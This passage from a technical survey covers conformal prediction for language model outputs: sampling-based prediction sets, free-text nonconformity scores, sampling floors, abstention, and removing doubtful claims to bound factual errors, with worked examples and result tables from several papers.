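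The expectation has to be non-decreasing in λ even after conditioning on two thresholds, the one that calibration produced and the one it would have produced if the new case had been included at the original target. It is not enough for a higher λ to help on average over all cases. The second threshold depends on the new case's unknown label, so a developer cannot check the condition directly. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that it should hold if a higher λ helps on average and the new case depends only weakly on the two thresholds. That is plausible with a large calibration set, but it is an assumption about the data, whereas nested sets satisfy the stricter condition by construction.

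The second row replaces a technical requirement with one that also holds for any finite list of thresholds. The requirement in the last row would be hard to meet by sampling alone, since no number of samples ensures a correct answer. The framework meets it by letting the system abstain at λ = ∞ and counting abstention as a success. When calibration returns an infinite threshold, the guarantee still holds formally but no longer ensures a correct answer.

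Conf-Gen also allows human ratings to determine admissibility without a reference answer. If people label each generated response separately, the same labels can be reused for many selection rules. Exchangeability applies to whole cases, each consisting of a prompt and its responses, so the responses within a case can depend on one another.

Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues ran their comparison on TriviaQA with LLaMA-13B and up to 20 samples, as in the original experiment. Their rule stops sampling when the highest answer probability exceeds λ, then removes exact duplicates. It returned fewer answers than the method of Quach and colleagues at most coverage targets up to 84 percent. This result did not depend on the relaxed assumptions. Drawing more answers can never remove a correct one, so ordinary conformal risk control would have been enough.

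Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues instead attribute the larger sets to earlier methods calibrating each threshold separately on its own share of the data. SCOPE-Gen does this, but they did not include it in the experiment. The method they tested chooses its three thresholds jointly. It also gives the stronger calibration-conditional guarantee, which by itself tends to make sets larger.

At targets of 85 percent and above, Conf-Gen's threshold became infinite and the system returned as many answers as it could. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say the older method avoids this through its filters. The filters can't be the full explanation, since they only remove answers and cannot raise coverage above what all 20 answers provide.

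Forcing each of the 20 sampled answers to differ from the previous ones was meant to get more out of the samples, but it produced longer answer lists than either independent sampling or the older method. The model's first answer was often correct and most trivia questions have few correct answers, so forcing the answers to vary mostly added wrong ones.

The same stopping rule can be applied to web agents, where each "response" is a complete attempt at a task such as finding a hotel. A language model acting as judge rated about 60 percent of single attempts successful. With an average of fewer than two attempts, Conf-Gen guaranteed that the sequence would contain a success at least 65 percent of the time, and with more attempts this rose to nearly 80 percent. Repeated attempts at a real booking could cost money, so Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suggest running them in a simulation and letting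 the user choose which plan to carry out.

### The correct response is not marked

These guarantees do not identify which response in a set is acceptable, so the user has to choose. With α = 0.1, 90% of sets contain at least one acceptable response, but a set of ten may also contain nine wrong ones. The 90% coverage does not apply to the response that the user picks.

The scores used to decide when to stop sampling do not reliably identify the correct response in a set. For a news article about hormone therapy for prostate cancer, Quach and colleagues' system returned two summaries, with scores of 0.51 and 0.91. The judge accepted only the first. A program that takes the highest-scoring response would have returned the wrong summary, even though the set counted as a success. A set with only one response requires no choice, but the error rate among such sets can be higher than α, as with single-option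 sets in multiple choice.

A set is therefore more useful when its members are easier to check. A programmer can run five candidate functions against a test, and someone who half remembers a name may recognize it in a list. But checking a radiology report means going back to the X-ray. In the SCOPE-Gen experiment, a radiologist would have had about seven reports to compare for each image, with up to a 30 percent chance that none was acceptable.

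## Scores for free-text answers and how they change set size

The nonconformity score largely determines how many answers a user has to check. Any score that the developer fixes before calibration gives valid coverage, but a poor one results in sets with many wrong answers.

Suppose a system samples five different answers to every question, exactly one of them correct, and ranks them by the probability the model assigns them. The correct answer ranks first on 80 percent of questions, second on 10 percent, and third on 10 percent. If the score is the rank, 90 percent coverage requires a threshold of 2, so every set contains two answers.

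Now suppose the system can recognize the hard questions and subtracts 1 from the score of every answer to them. The threshold falls to 1, so the sets include one answer to an easy question and two to a hard one. Coverage is still 90 percent, but the sets average 1.2 answers instead of 2. Both scores rank the answers within each question the same way, but the second produces smaller sets because it is comparable across questions.

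### Likelihood depends on wording

Quach and colleagues use a length-normalized likelihood, which multiplies the probabilities of an answer's tokens and then adjusts for length. Without the adjustment, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.5 scores higher than a ten-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, because 0.9¹⁰ is only 0.35. The adjustment raises the longer answer's score to 0.54, above the shorter answer's 0.5.

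This score needs token probabilities, but it gives each answer a precise value even if the model produces that answer only once. A fact to which the model gives high total probability can still score badly if the model spreads that probability over many phrasings. Summing the probabilities of all correct phrasings would fix this, but *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes that sum as intractable.

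### Frequency produces ties

How often an answer appears among repeated samples can replace token probabilities, but only roughly. In *API Is Enough*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2024) calculated that estimating an answer's probability to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, can take 9,604 samples. But conformal prediction depends only on the order of the scores, so they used only 20 or 30 samples.

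With so few samples, many answers have the same frequency. Ten samples allow only ten values, from 0.1 to 1. Suppose the correct answer appears at least twice on 83 percent of questions, exactly once on 12 percent and never on 5 percent. Including only answers that appear at least twice gives 83 percent coverage, and lowering the threshold to one appearance gives 95 percent. To guarantee 90 percent, the system has to include every answer the model gave. If one answer appeared four times and six others once each, the set grows from one answer to seven.

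Breaking ties at random would bring coverage back to 90 percent by admitting about 58 percent of the one-off answers, which cuts the average set for that question to 4.5. A tie-breaker that carries some information about correctness can do better. Su and colleagues use two, in the score

N(y) = −F(y) + λ₁H − λ₂S(y).

F(y) is the share of samples for a question that give answer y. H is the entropy of those sampled answers, scaled to run from 0 when they all agree to 1 when they all differ. S(y) measures how similar y is to the most frequent answer, using numerical representations of the two texts. H separates answers with equal F across different questions, while S separates them within the same question.

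For example, if an answer appears three times in ten and its only rival appears seven times, the entropy is 0.27. If the counts are instead 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the entropy is 0.80. The entropy term therefore gives a better score to the answer with three appearances in the first case, where the model mostly chose its rival, than in the second, where it was the model's most frequent answer. Experiments are needed to show whether this ordering helps.

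Su and colleagues compared their score with two methods that use the model's probabilities. The table gives average set sizes for Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA and on WebQuestions, a collection of questions that people typed into a search engine.

| Dataset, α | Split conformal with probabilities | Quach and colleagues | Su and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.20 | 2.25 | 2.29 | 2.19 |
| TriviaQA, 0.25 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.43 |
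| TriviaQA, 0.30 | 1.21 | 1.28 | 1.08 |
| WebQuestions, 0.35 | 4.61 | 4.54 | 5.33 |
| WebQuestions, 0.40 | 3.01 | 2.86 | 2.68 |
| WebQuestions, 0.50 | 1.39 | 1.27 | 1.06 |

The gains are modest, and the new score did worse at the strictest WebQuestions target. Still, the results show that users lose little without access to probabilities, at least with this 2023 model. The tie-breakers mattered much more. In a separate TriviaQA test at α = 0.2, frequency alone gave the highest coverage but sets of nearly 6.5 answers, compared with 4.27 for the full score.

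The basic proof of the coverage guarantee does not strictly apply here because the final score depends slightly on the calibration set. Su and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ by comparing sets on validation questions, but the thresholds for those sets came from the calibration data. Observed coverage was still within 0.3 percentage points of every target in the Llama-2-13B tests.

### Counting meanings instead of strings

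Suppose ten samples contain "Paris" five times, "The capital is Paris" twice, "Paris, France" once and "Lyon" twice. If each distinct string counts as an answer, there are four answers, and "Lyon" is as frequent as the correct answer "The capital is Paris". Grouping the strings by meaning leaves two answers with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, which changes the scores as well as the number of items in the set.

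Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *ConU*, group the samples this way before scoring them. Their self-consistency score for an answer y, with K distinct meanings y₁ to y_K, is

U(y) = 1 − ½F(y) − ½ · (1/K) Σₖ S(y, yₖ)F(yₖ).

F is now the frequency of a meaning, and S is a similarity rating from a separate language model. An answer gets a low score, which is better, if many samples share its meaning and the other common meanings are similar to it. If seven samples share one meaning, three share another, and the similarity between the two meanings is 0.2, the majority answer scores 0.46 and the minority answer 0.74. If all ten samples share one meaning, the score is 0.

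ConU's guarantee assumes that the samples include a correct answer. With ten samples and α = 0.1, coverage was between 90 and 94 percent in 27 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, sets averaged 2.19 answers for LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, 1.96 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 1.03 for LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, these averages rose to 3.40, 2.49 and 2.15.

The exception was LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on MedQA, which had 100 percent coverage and the largest sets, at 4.28. Its coverage was also 100 percent at α = 0.05 and α = 0.01, which suggests that nearly everything already passed the threshold at α = 0.1. The large sets may therefore partly reflect ties or a coarse score.

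Even when a score groups responses by meaning, the size of the set depends on whether rewordings are counted separately. ConU defines its set as a collection of sampled responses but doesn't specify whether two phrasings of one answer count once or twice. Su and colleagues count distinct responses, and their similarity term favors responses close to the most common one. This can fill a set with rewordings, so a set of five responses may contain only two different answers.

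Counting distinct meanings is closer to what a user cares about, but the count depends on how responses are grouped. ConU treats two responses as equivalent if their similarity exceeds 0.7. *Sample then Identify* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) instead requires each response to imply the other. A rule that is too loose can merge a correct answer with a wrong one and make the set look smaller than it is.

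Wang, Geng and colleagues found that set size distinguished models more consistently across error rates after they removed answers with the same meaning. They tested this on Video-MME, a multiple-choice benchmark about videos, where duplicates are more likely to be repeated options than paraphrases, so the result is weak evidence about open text. They also replaced plain frequency with a score that adds up an answer's similarity to the other answers, weighted by those answers' frequencies. On the same benchmark, this reduced the average set size by 2 to 10 percent, depending on the model.

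### Average sizes that reveal little about the model

The entropy in Su and colleagues' score describes disagreement among complete answers. Xu (2025), in *TECP*, instead measures the model's uncertainty at each token. If the model gives probability p_t(v) to each possible token v at step t, the score is

U(y) = −Σₜ Σᵥ p_t(v) log p_t(v).

The formula requires the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, although the paper calls the method "logit-free". The formula also adds up entropy without adjusting for length, so longer answers tend to score worse.

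Xu tested six open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. With ten samples and α = 0.1, the average set size was between 8.95 and 9.02 for every model on both datasets. It was about 5 at α = 0.5 and about 1 at α = 0.9. Including each sample with probability 1−α, regardless of its content, would give about the same sizes.

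One possible explanation is that calibration used the scores of all sampled answers, which Xu describes as a permissible but more conservative alternative to using only the correct ones. A threshold with 90 percent of all answers below it admits about nine in ten answers, whether or not they are correct. This would also explain why coverage was mostly between 94 and 100 percent rather than near 90. Individual sets could still vary in size, but their average size would not show which model is more accurate.

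COPU, from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *COPU*, changes the candidates as well as the score. It samples five answers, removes repeated strings and adds the reference answer if the model did not produce it. The model then reads the question with each candidate, and COPU multiplies the probabilities of the candidate's tokens. Finally, it rescales these products p(y) across the candidates:

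s(x, y) = 1 − exp(p(y)) / Σ_z exp(p(z)).

Because the formula exponentiates probabilities rather than logits, the score depends heavily on the number of candidates. An answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.29 if there is one very improbable alternative, and 0.62 if there are four.

At α = 0.1, coverage ranged from 87 to 97 percent across six models and four datasets. On TriviaQA, prediction sets averaged 2.48 answers for Llama-2-7B, 1.98 for Llama-3-8B, and 1.02 for both Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B. Wang, Jiang and colleagues interpret the smaller sets as a sign of greater confidence. But when they switched to a cumulative score, four of the six models still averaged fewer than two answers on every dataset, with coverage of at least 95 percent. This would happen if those models usually produced one distinct string and COPU added the reference to it, in which case the small sets mainly reflect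 a short candidate list.

COPU also adds the reference answer to test questions, which is impossible in real use because the correct answer is unknown. This makes its comparison with other methods uneven, since only COPU could include a correct answer that the model never gave. With Llama-2-7B and a 75 percent coverage target on TriviaQA, COPU covered 74.5 percent with an average of 1.47 answers, while Su and colleagues' method covered 64.6 percent with an average of 3.14.

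### When set size measures uncertainty

Within one system, a larger set can indicate a harder question, but this depends on the score. Suppose one rule keeps every answer with a frequency of at least 0.2, while a cumulative rule adds answers from most to least common as long as those already added account for at most 70 percent of the samples. If ten samples all agree, both rules return one answer. If they give ten different answers, the first rule returns an empty set and the cumulative rule returns eight answers.

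Su and colleagues' entropy term works against this pattern, because it worsens the score of every answer to a question on which the samples disagree. That can lower the average set size by leaving hard questions with few answers or none. At α = 0.3 on TriviaQA, their sets averaged 1.08 answers, even though at least 8 percent of the sets must have been empty. Overall coverage was 70.3 percent, while the lowest coverage reported for any set size was 76.7 percent, which is possible only if the second figure leaves out empty sets.

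Even with a suitable score, a small set shows that the model's sampled answers agree, not that the model knows the answer. A model that repeats the same wrong answer ten times gets a set of one. A large set may reflect an ambiguous question. South Africa has three capitals, one for each branch of government, so a model that names all three may be well informed.

Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, tries to separate these causes. The model restates or clarifies the question in five ways, and the system samples answers to each version. Disagreement between answers to different versions counts as ambiguity, and disagreement among answers to the same version counts as missing knowledge. Both measures can raise the limit of a cumulative rule over meanings. Azizi chooses the weight of the missing-knowledge measure on one part of the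 data and sets the threshold on another, which avoids the problem in Su and colleagues' procedure. However, the average set size was similar to that of a version that used only the ambiguity measure.

Comparing set sizes across papers is harder still. These are results on TriviaQA:

| Method | Model | Target, observed coverage | Average size | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Llama-2-13B | 80%, 80.1% | 2.19 | Allows empty sets |
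| ConU | LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 90%, 91.7% | 2.19 | Assumes a correct answer among the samples |
| COPU | Llama-2-7B | 90%, 89.8% | 2.48 | Adds the reference answer |
| TECP | Six models | 90%, mostly 94–100% | 8.99–9.02 | Size follows from α |

The first two averages are identical, but the methods differ in their coverage targets and in what they assume about the samples. A fair comparison of scores keeps the model, the sampled answers, α and the counting rule the same. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) does this when comparing a score from a model's internal layers with scores based on entropy and frequency. Recent tests also use newer models, though not the largest commercial ones. Azizi tests models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) tests models with up to 72 billion, but it studies whether scores can certify a target error rate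 rather than set size.

Comparing models by set size requires similar care. On MSVD, a dataset of open questions about short videos, Wang, Geng and colleagues found that PandaGPT-13B was right 86 percent of the time and returned 2.21 answers on average. The smaller PandaGPT-7B was right 77 percent of the time and returned 1.12. The coverage target was 81 percent, so the larger model could have met it with a single answer each time. Its extra answers probably reflect how answers were scored or how many were sampled. Wang, Geng and colleagues argue instead that set size captures uncertainty that accuracy misses.

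Developers can check whether set size is informative in their own system by measuring how often sets of each size miss the correct answer. Wang, Geng and colleagues did this for Gemini-1.5-Pro on Video-MME, with a 19 percent limit on the overall error rate. The highest error rate for any set size was 20.7 percent with plain frequency and 16.7 percent with the similarity-weighted score.

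## When no sampled answer is correct

If none of the sampled answers is correct, the prediction set cannot contain a correct answer at any threshold. The lowest error rate a system can reach is therefore the share of prompts for which the model gives no correct answer within the sampling budget.

### The sampling floor

This limit, the sampling floor, is the error rate of a system that always uses its full budget of k samples and returns every answer. In the earlier example, each response was correct with probability 0.6 on half of the prompts and 0.05 on the other half. The floor is then

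½ × 0.4^k + ½ × 0.95^k.

| Samples per prompt | Lowest reachable error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 20 | 17.9% |
| 32 | 9.7% |
| 45 | 5.0% |
| 77 | 1.0% |

A 10 percent target takes 32 samples, as calculated earlier, so it can't be met with the budget of 20 in Quach and colleagues' experiments. They point out that each budget has a band of useful targets. With 20 samples, the band in this example runs from about 18 to 67.5 percent. A system that returned only its first answer would already meet any target above 67.5 percent.

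The floor in the table falls towards zero because every prompt there has some chance of a correct response. Real models also get prompts they cannot answer correctly. If these make up 10 percent of prompts, the floor stays at or above 10 percent no matter how many samples the system draws.

### Assuming the problem away

Some methods simply assume that the samples include a correct answer, as ConU does. Calibration can enforce the same condition by dropping every prompt without one, which makes the usual proof work again. But the guarantee then applies only to new prompts for which the model also produces a correct answer:

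P(the set contains a correct answer | at least one sample is correct) ≥ 1−α.

In the mixed example with 20 samples, about 82 percent of prompts have at least one correct sampled answer. A guarantee of 90 percent coverage among these prompts ensures only about 74 percent coverage over all prompts. The prompts excluded from calibration are almost all hard ones, so the share of hard prompts in the calibration set falls from 50 to 39 percent. Because checking whether a new prompt qualifies requires knowing the correct answer, a user can't tell whether the 90 percent guarantee applies to their prediction set.

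Quach and colleagues instead count the failed prompts as errors, so calibration may return no valid configuration. The developer then has to find a better model, raise the sampling budget or accept a higher α.

### Calibrating for the floor

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, estimate the lowest feasible error rate before setting a threshold. They draw K answers for each of n calibration prompts, count the m prompts for which none of the K answers is acceptable, and use m/(n+1) as the estimate. If the user's α is at least that high, they use conformal risk control to set a confidence threshold, again counting the m prompts as errors. The resulting guarantee is marginal over all prompts, including those the model cannot answer.

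The stated floor is slightly too low for the paper's calibration rule. Even when the system returns every sample, the rule requires (m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α, where m is the number of failures among n calibration prompts. With 18 failures among 99 prompts, the estimated floor is 18 percent, but the rule requires α to be at least 19 percent. The difference was only 0.05 percentage points in the main experiments, which used 2,000 calibration questions per dataset.

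More seriously, the estimate can make an impossible target look feasible. Suppose the true error floor is 12 percent and the developer wants 10 percent. With 99 calibration prompts, the rule finds a threshold if at most 9 fail, which happens in about 24 percent of calibrations. The developer would then deploy a system with a stated error rate of 10 percent and a true error rate of at least 12 percent. A calibration-conditional method limits the chance of this to δ.

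Li and colleagues tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on six sets of questions, including medical and financial ones, with a budget of K = 20 samples. Coverage was near or above its target whenever α exceeded the estimated floor, and typically fell short otherwise. The shortfalls follow from the definition of the floor, so only the results for α above the floor test the method. Larger budgets lowered the floor, but each additional sample helped less than the one before.

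The floor also depends on the admission function. Li and colleagues accepted an answer if its similarity to the reference exceeded a cutoff, and repeated the tests with cutoffs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. A stricter cutoff raises the floor even though the model's answers are the same. A developer could therefore make a target feasible by loosening the definition of a correct answer.

### Predicting which prompts the model can answer

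Azizi uses "matchability" for the share of prompts with a correct answer among the samples. It equals 1 minus the floor, so it is the highest coverage that any set of samples can reach. He drew 50 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, matchability ranged from 21 percent, for Gemma-4-E4B on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, to 100 percent. Only two combinations reached the target of 90 percent coverage. In 16 of the 18, coverage equaled matchability, so the sets included every correct answer the model produced.

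These sets were still small. Gemma's averaged 1.66 distinct answers on SimpleQA, although four out of five contained no correct answer. Drawing more samples is unlikely to help much when 50 samples yield fewer than two distinct answers on average. A larger model helped only a little in a separate comparison on the same questions, where matchability rose from 61 percent with Qwen3-8B to 66 percent with Qwen3-32B.

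Since the floor varies so much between questions, Azizi trains a classifier to predict from the question alone whether the samples will include a correct answer. He then calibrates only on prompts that the classifier labels answerable. Unlike the condition created by dropping failed prompts, this label is available for a new prompt before the model answers it. If ρ is the share of prompts labeled answerable that nevertheless get no correct sample, coverage within the group satisfies

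1−α−ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1−ρ.

Coverage in the group is at most 1 − ρ, where ρ is the share of prompts with no correct sample, because a set built from the samples can't contain a correct answer for those prompts. The lower limit is 1 − α − ρ. Calibration gives a prompt with no correct sample the worst possible score, but a loose enough threshold admits even that score, although the set still contains no correct answer. In the worst case this happens for every such prompt, which lowers coverage to ρ below the target of 1 − α. With α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, coverage is between 70 and 80 percent.

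In 78 evaluations with a usable classifier, coverage averaged 74 percent on the prompts the classifier kept and 65 percent over all prompts. Coverage improved but was still far from 90 percent. The improvement comes from choosing easier prompts rather than from better sets, so a developer needs to know how many prompts the classifier excludes. In the other 42 evaluations, the classifier was too weak or the data contained only one kind of prompt. For these, Azizi used the true labels as a reference, which a deployed system could not do.

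### Adding "everything else" to the set

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) removes the floor on the error rate by adding a label, "everything else", that stands for every answer the model did not produce. Like KnowNo's "an option not listed here", the label makes any target error rate reachable but gives the user almost no information. With a floor of 18 percent and a target of 10 percent, at least 8 percent of prompts must get a set that is correct only because it includes the label. The label must appear in more sets than that unless the system can recognize exactly which prompts need it.

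To decide when to add the label, the method estimates the missing mass, the probability that the correct answer is not yet among the samples. The classical Good–Turing estimator for this is the share of samples whose answer appeared only once. For ten samples, the estimate is 0.3 if three have answers that appeared only once, and zero if all ten have the same answer.

Noorani and colleagues show that, for a fixed average number of samples, the best policy keeps sampling each prompt until one more sample would reduce its missing mass by less than a threshold shared by all prompts. In the mixed example, the first sample for an easy prompt lowers the chance of having no correct answer by 0.6, and the fourth lowers it by only 0.04. The first sample for a hard prompt lowers it by 0.05, so after three samples on an easy prompt, the next sample is more useful on a hard one.

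This result assumes that the model's answers follow the same distribution as the correct ones. Calibration keeps coverage valid even if this assumption fails, but the missing-mass estimate can then be misleading. For example, if a model repeats one wrong answer, its estimated missing mass is zero even though the correct answer is missing. Noorani and colleagues report fewer uninformative sets than earlier sampling methods on three open-ended tasks. Azizi later compared ways of deciding when to add such a label on 29 combinations of model and dataset, with a 90 percent coverage target.

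| Rule | Prompts given the label | Share of those with no correct sample | Coverage, counting the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good–Turing estimate | 88% | 37% | 98.9% |
| Noorani and colleagues' calibration step | 85% | 38% | 98.7% |
| Azizi's trained detector | 46% | 57% | 92.4% |

The first two rules assigned the label to most prompts and exceeded the coverage target. The Good–Turing estimate was only slightly better than chance at ranking prompts by whether they lacked a correct sample. The trained detector did better, but 43 percent of its labels went to prompts for which the model had produced a correct answer. Azizi ran these tests on a competing method and included only its calibration step, not its sampling policy.

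### Declining to answer

A system can also give a single answer when it is confident and otherwise say "I don't know". *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) bounds the probability that the system answers and is wrong. Abstention never counts as an error, so the sampling floor no longer limits which α a user can choose, but the system becomes less useful the more often it abstains.

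In the simplest version of their method:

1. The model gives its most likely answer and ten more random samples.
2. The same model judges how many of the ten match the first answer, and this count is the confidence score.
3. The system answers if the count is at least λ, and otherwise abstains.
4. Calibration picks the smallest λ for which (m+1)/(n+1) ≤ α, where m is the number of calibration prompts that get a wrong answer at that λ.

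Raising λ can only turn answers into abstentions, so it never increases the loss, and conformal risk control applies directly. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the system may answer at most four calibration prompts incorrectly.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested the method with Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of questions that describe a person's day and ask when they could have done something else. The Temporal Sequences questions often drew long answers. The method kept the error rate within its bound on both datasets. Compared with a score based on the answer's probability, it abstained much less on Temporal Sequences and about as often on TriviaQA. However, an automatic judge counted the errors on Temporal Sequences, and the researchers calculated that the true error rate could be up to 5 percentage points higher than the measured rate.

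### Wrong answers among all prompts and among answers

The guarantee from conformal abstention is a joint probability, averaged over all prompts, including those the system declines. Someone who has just received an answer wants the conditional probability that it is wrong:

P(wrong | answered) = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered).

If the system answers 40 percent of prompts, a 5 percent bound on the joint probability of answering and being wrong permits errors in 12.5 percent of its answers. If it answers 10 percent of prompts, half of its answers can be wrong, and if it answers 5 percent, all of them can be. Deleting every claim from a longer response has the same effect as abstaining, so the joint bound also permits a higher error rate among responses that keep at least one claim.

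The joint probability is still useful to an operator who wants to limit the total number of wrong answers. With 10,000 prompts a day and a 5 percent bound, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 500 a day, regardless of how many prompts the system answers. But a drop in wrong answers may only mean that the system is answering fewer prompts.

Bounding the conditional error is harder because it can rise as the system becomes more cautious. Suppose the system answers ten prompts and gets one wrong. If a higher threshold removes five correct answers and keeps the wrong one, the error rate among answers rises from 10 to 20 percent. Ordinary conformal risk control does not allow the error rate to rise with the threshold. Learn then Test can handle this case by counting errors only among the calibration prompts that the system answers at a given threshold, which leaves fewer prompts to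 calibrate on. To certify a conditional error of at most 5 percent with δ = 0.1, even a system with no errors needs 45 answered calibration prompts, or about 113 prompts in total if it answers 40 percent of them.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* addresses the conditional probability from the other direction. The user chooses how often the system should answer, say r = 40 percent of the time, and calibration sets the uncertainty threshold to match. This step needs no correctness labels. The method then uses labeled calibration answers and Bayes' rule to estimate how often the given answers are correct:

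P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

If the model is right on 50 percent of all prompts, and the system answers 40 percent of prompts while keeping 70 percent of the model's correct answers, then 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 87.5 percent of the answers given are correct. The user cannot request 95 percent correctness in advance, but can lower r and check whether the percentage rises.

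The paper presents its version of this formula as a finite-sample lower bound, but it uses the model's accuracy on the calibration set as if it were the true accuracy. With 100 calibration prompts and a true accuracy of 50 percent, a calibration accuracy of 55 percent would not be unusual. The formula would then give a lower bound of about 94 percent in the example, although only 87.5 percent of the answers are correct. In a test with Gemma-3-4B on simple factual questions, observed correctness exceeded the calculated bound at every threshold, which is encouraging but doesn't fix the proof.

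The uncertainty score combines the probabilities of the answer's tokens with measurements of the model's internal activity, chosen to show how strongly the model's stored knowledge affects the answer. Across six datasets, an average of 75 percent of the answers given were correct, the highest of the methods compared. Constructing and training the score uses 80 percent of each dataset, while calibration uses only 10 percent. The score's advantage over other scores shrank as the system answered more prompts, because a system that answers every prompt is only as accurate as the model itself.

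## Removing doubtful claims to bound factual errors

If a biography contains nine true statements and one false one, a system that either answers or abstains must return all ten or none. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) instead delete the claims most likely to be false and return the rest. Calibration sets the cutoff for deletion so that, with probability at least 1−α, the remaining text contains no false claim.

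### How one answer can stand for a set

This method returns a single text, but it still relies on a prediction set. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Mohri and Hashimoto associate every answer y with the set of all statements that entail it:

E(y) = { y′ : y′ entails y }.

Their example is the question of where Abraham Lincoln was born. The full answer is Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky. If a model answers "Kentucky", the set contains every place in the state, including the farm, so the answer is correct. If it answers "Louisville, Kentucky", the set contains only places in Louisville, so the answer is wrong. An answer is correct exactly when its set contains the full answer, so a coverage guarantee for the set is also a correctness guarantee for the answer.

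A less specific answer has a larger set. "The United States" covers every place in Kentucky and in the other states. An answer that makes no claim has the largest set, because every statement entails it.

Removing doubtful claims avoids two of the difficulties with open text. The answer itself describes the set, so nobody has to list its members. Sampling also no longer limits how low the error rate can be set, because a text without claims cannot be false. The method can meet any α of at least 1/(n+1), although it may have to return empty answers.

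This construction requires a reference for each calibration prompt and a judge who decides whether the reference entails a given claim. The reference can be as broad as everything a person can find through Google.

The proof considers a series of increasingly cautious versions of each response. A response's nonconformity score is the lowest threshold at which its version and all more cautious versions are correct. The more cautious versions must be included because a language model that rewrites an answer in vaguer terms could introduce a new error. The usual ranking argument then gives a correctness rate of at least 1−α. If each version's set contains the previous version's set, as it does when the system only deletes claims, the rate is also at most 1−α + 1/(n+1).

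### The filter with nine calibration responses

In practice, the procedure has six steps:

1. A language model splits each calibration response into claims.
2. A scorer gives each claim a confidence value, here between 0 and 1.
3. The judge labels each claim true or false.
4. For each response, the developer records the highest score of any false claim. This is the response's threshold, because deleting every claim at or below it leaves only true ones. A response without false claims gets a threshold of minus infinity.
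5. The ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these thresholds becomes the cutoff.
6. For a new response, the system splits and scores the claims, deletes those at or below the cutoff, and has a language model merge the rest into readable text.

Suppose one calibration response has five claims, with scores of 0.90 (true), 0.70 (true), 0.55 (false), 0.40 (true) and 0.20 (false). Its threshold is 0.55. Removing every claim at or below that score removes both false claims, but also the true one that scored 0.40.

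Suppose that nine calibration responses, including this one, have thresholds of 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.60, 0.74 and 0.91. With α = 0.2, the formula gives 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the cutoff is the eighth smallest threshold, 0.74. A new response whose four claims score 0.95, 0.80, 0.62 and 0.30 keeps the first two.

The claim that scored 0.62 may well be true, but the system deletes it because false claims in other responses scored as high as 0.74. With probability 80 percent, the cutoff is at least as high as the new response's own threshold, which nobody can compute without labels.

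With so few calibration responses, lowering the allowed error rate soon removes every claim. With α = 0.1, the cutoff rises to 0.91 and the new response keeps only one claim. With α = 0.05, the cutoff is infinite, so every response is empty.

Strictly speaking, the judge should check every shortened version of each calibration response. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by assuming that the merging step neither adds nor removes claims. A merged text is then correct exactly when all its claims are, so the judge needs to label each claim only once. The labels do not depend on the scores, so the developer can reuse them to calibrate a different scorer.

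### An earlier method for highlighting sentences

Quach and colleagues had already applied a similar idea to their sets of sampled responses. Their system splits every response into sentences and highlights those whose confidence is at least γ. It uses Learn then Test to find values of γ for which, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration set, at most a fraction α of prompts have any incorrect sentence highlighted. Of the values that pass, the system uses the one that highlights the most sentences on average.

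During calibration, Quach and colleagues used all 20 sampled responses for each prompt instead of the smaller set that the stopping rule produces. Extra responses can add highlighted errors but cannot remove any, so the guarantee also covers the smaller set.

Confidence in a sentence can come from the model's own probability for it or from a separate classifier. In a comparison of the two, the classifier's selections covered more of the human reference texts. The model's probability depends on the preceding text, so a correct sentence that follows a wrong one can score badly.

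In the earlier X-ray example, the system highlighted some sentences, such as one about the normal outline of the heart, but not the inaccurate sentence about scarring. It highlighted nothing for the more difficult X-ray. However, these examples used α = 0.7, so the guarantee allowed an incorrect highlight for up to 70 percent of prompts.

The judge was also lenient, because it accepted any sentence with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.4 against some sentence in the reference. It would accept "there is no edema" if the reference contained "there is mild edema", since that pair scores 0.75.

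### What the error rate counts

Both methods bound the share of responses that contain any false claim, but not the share of claims that are false. Suppose α = 0.1 and 900 of 1,000 filtered responses contain one true claim each, while the other 100 contain ten false claims each. The error rate is 10 percent, as intended, but more than half of all the claims are false.

Requiring every claim in a response to be true is usually stricter than limiting false claims. If each claim is true with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a response with 14 claims is entirely true only 49 percent of the time. Filtering therefore tends to remove many true claims from long responses.

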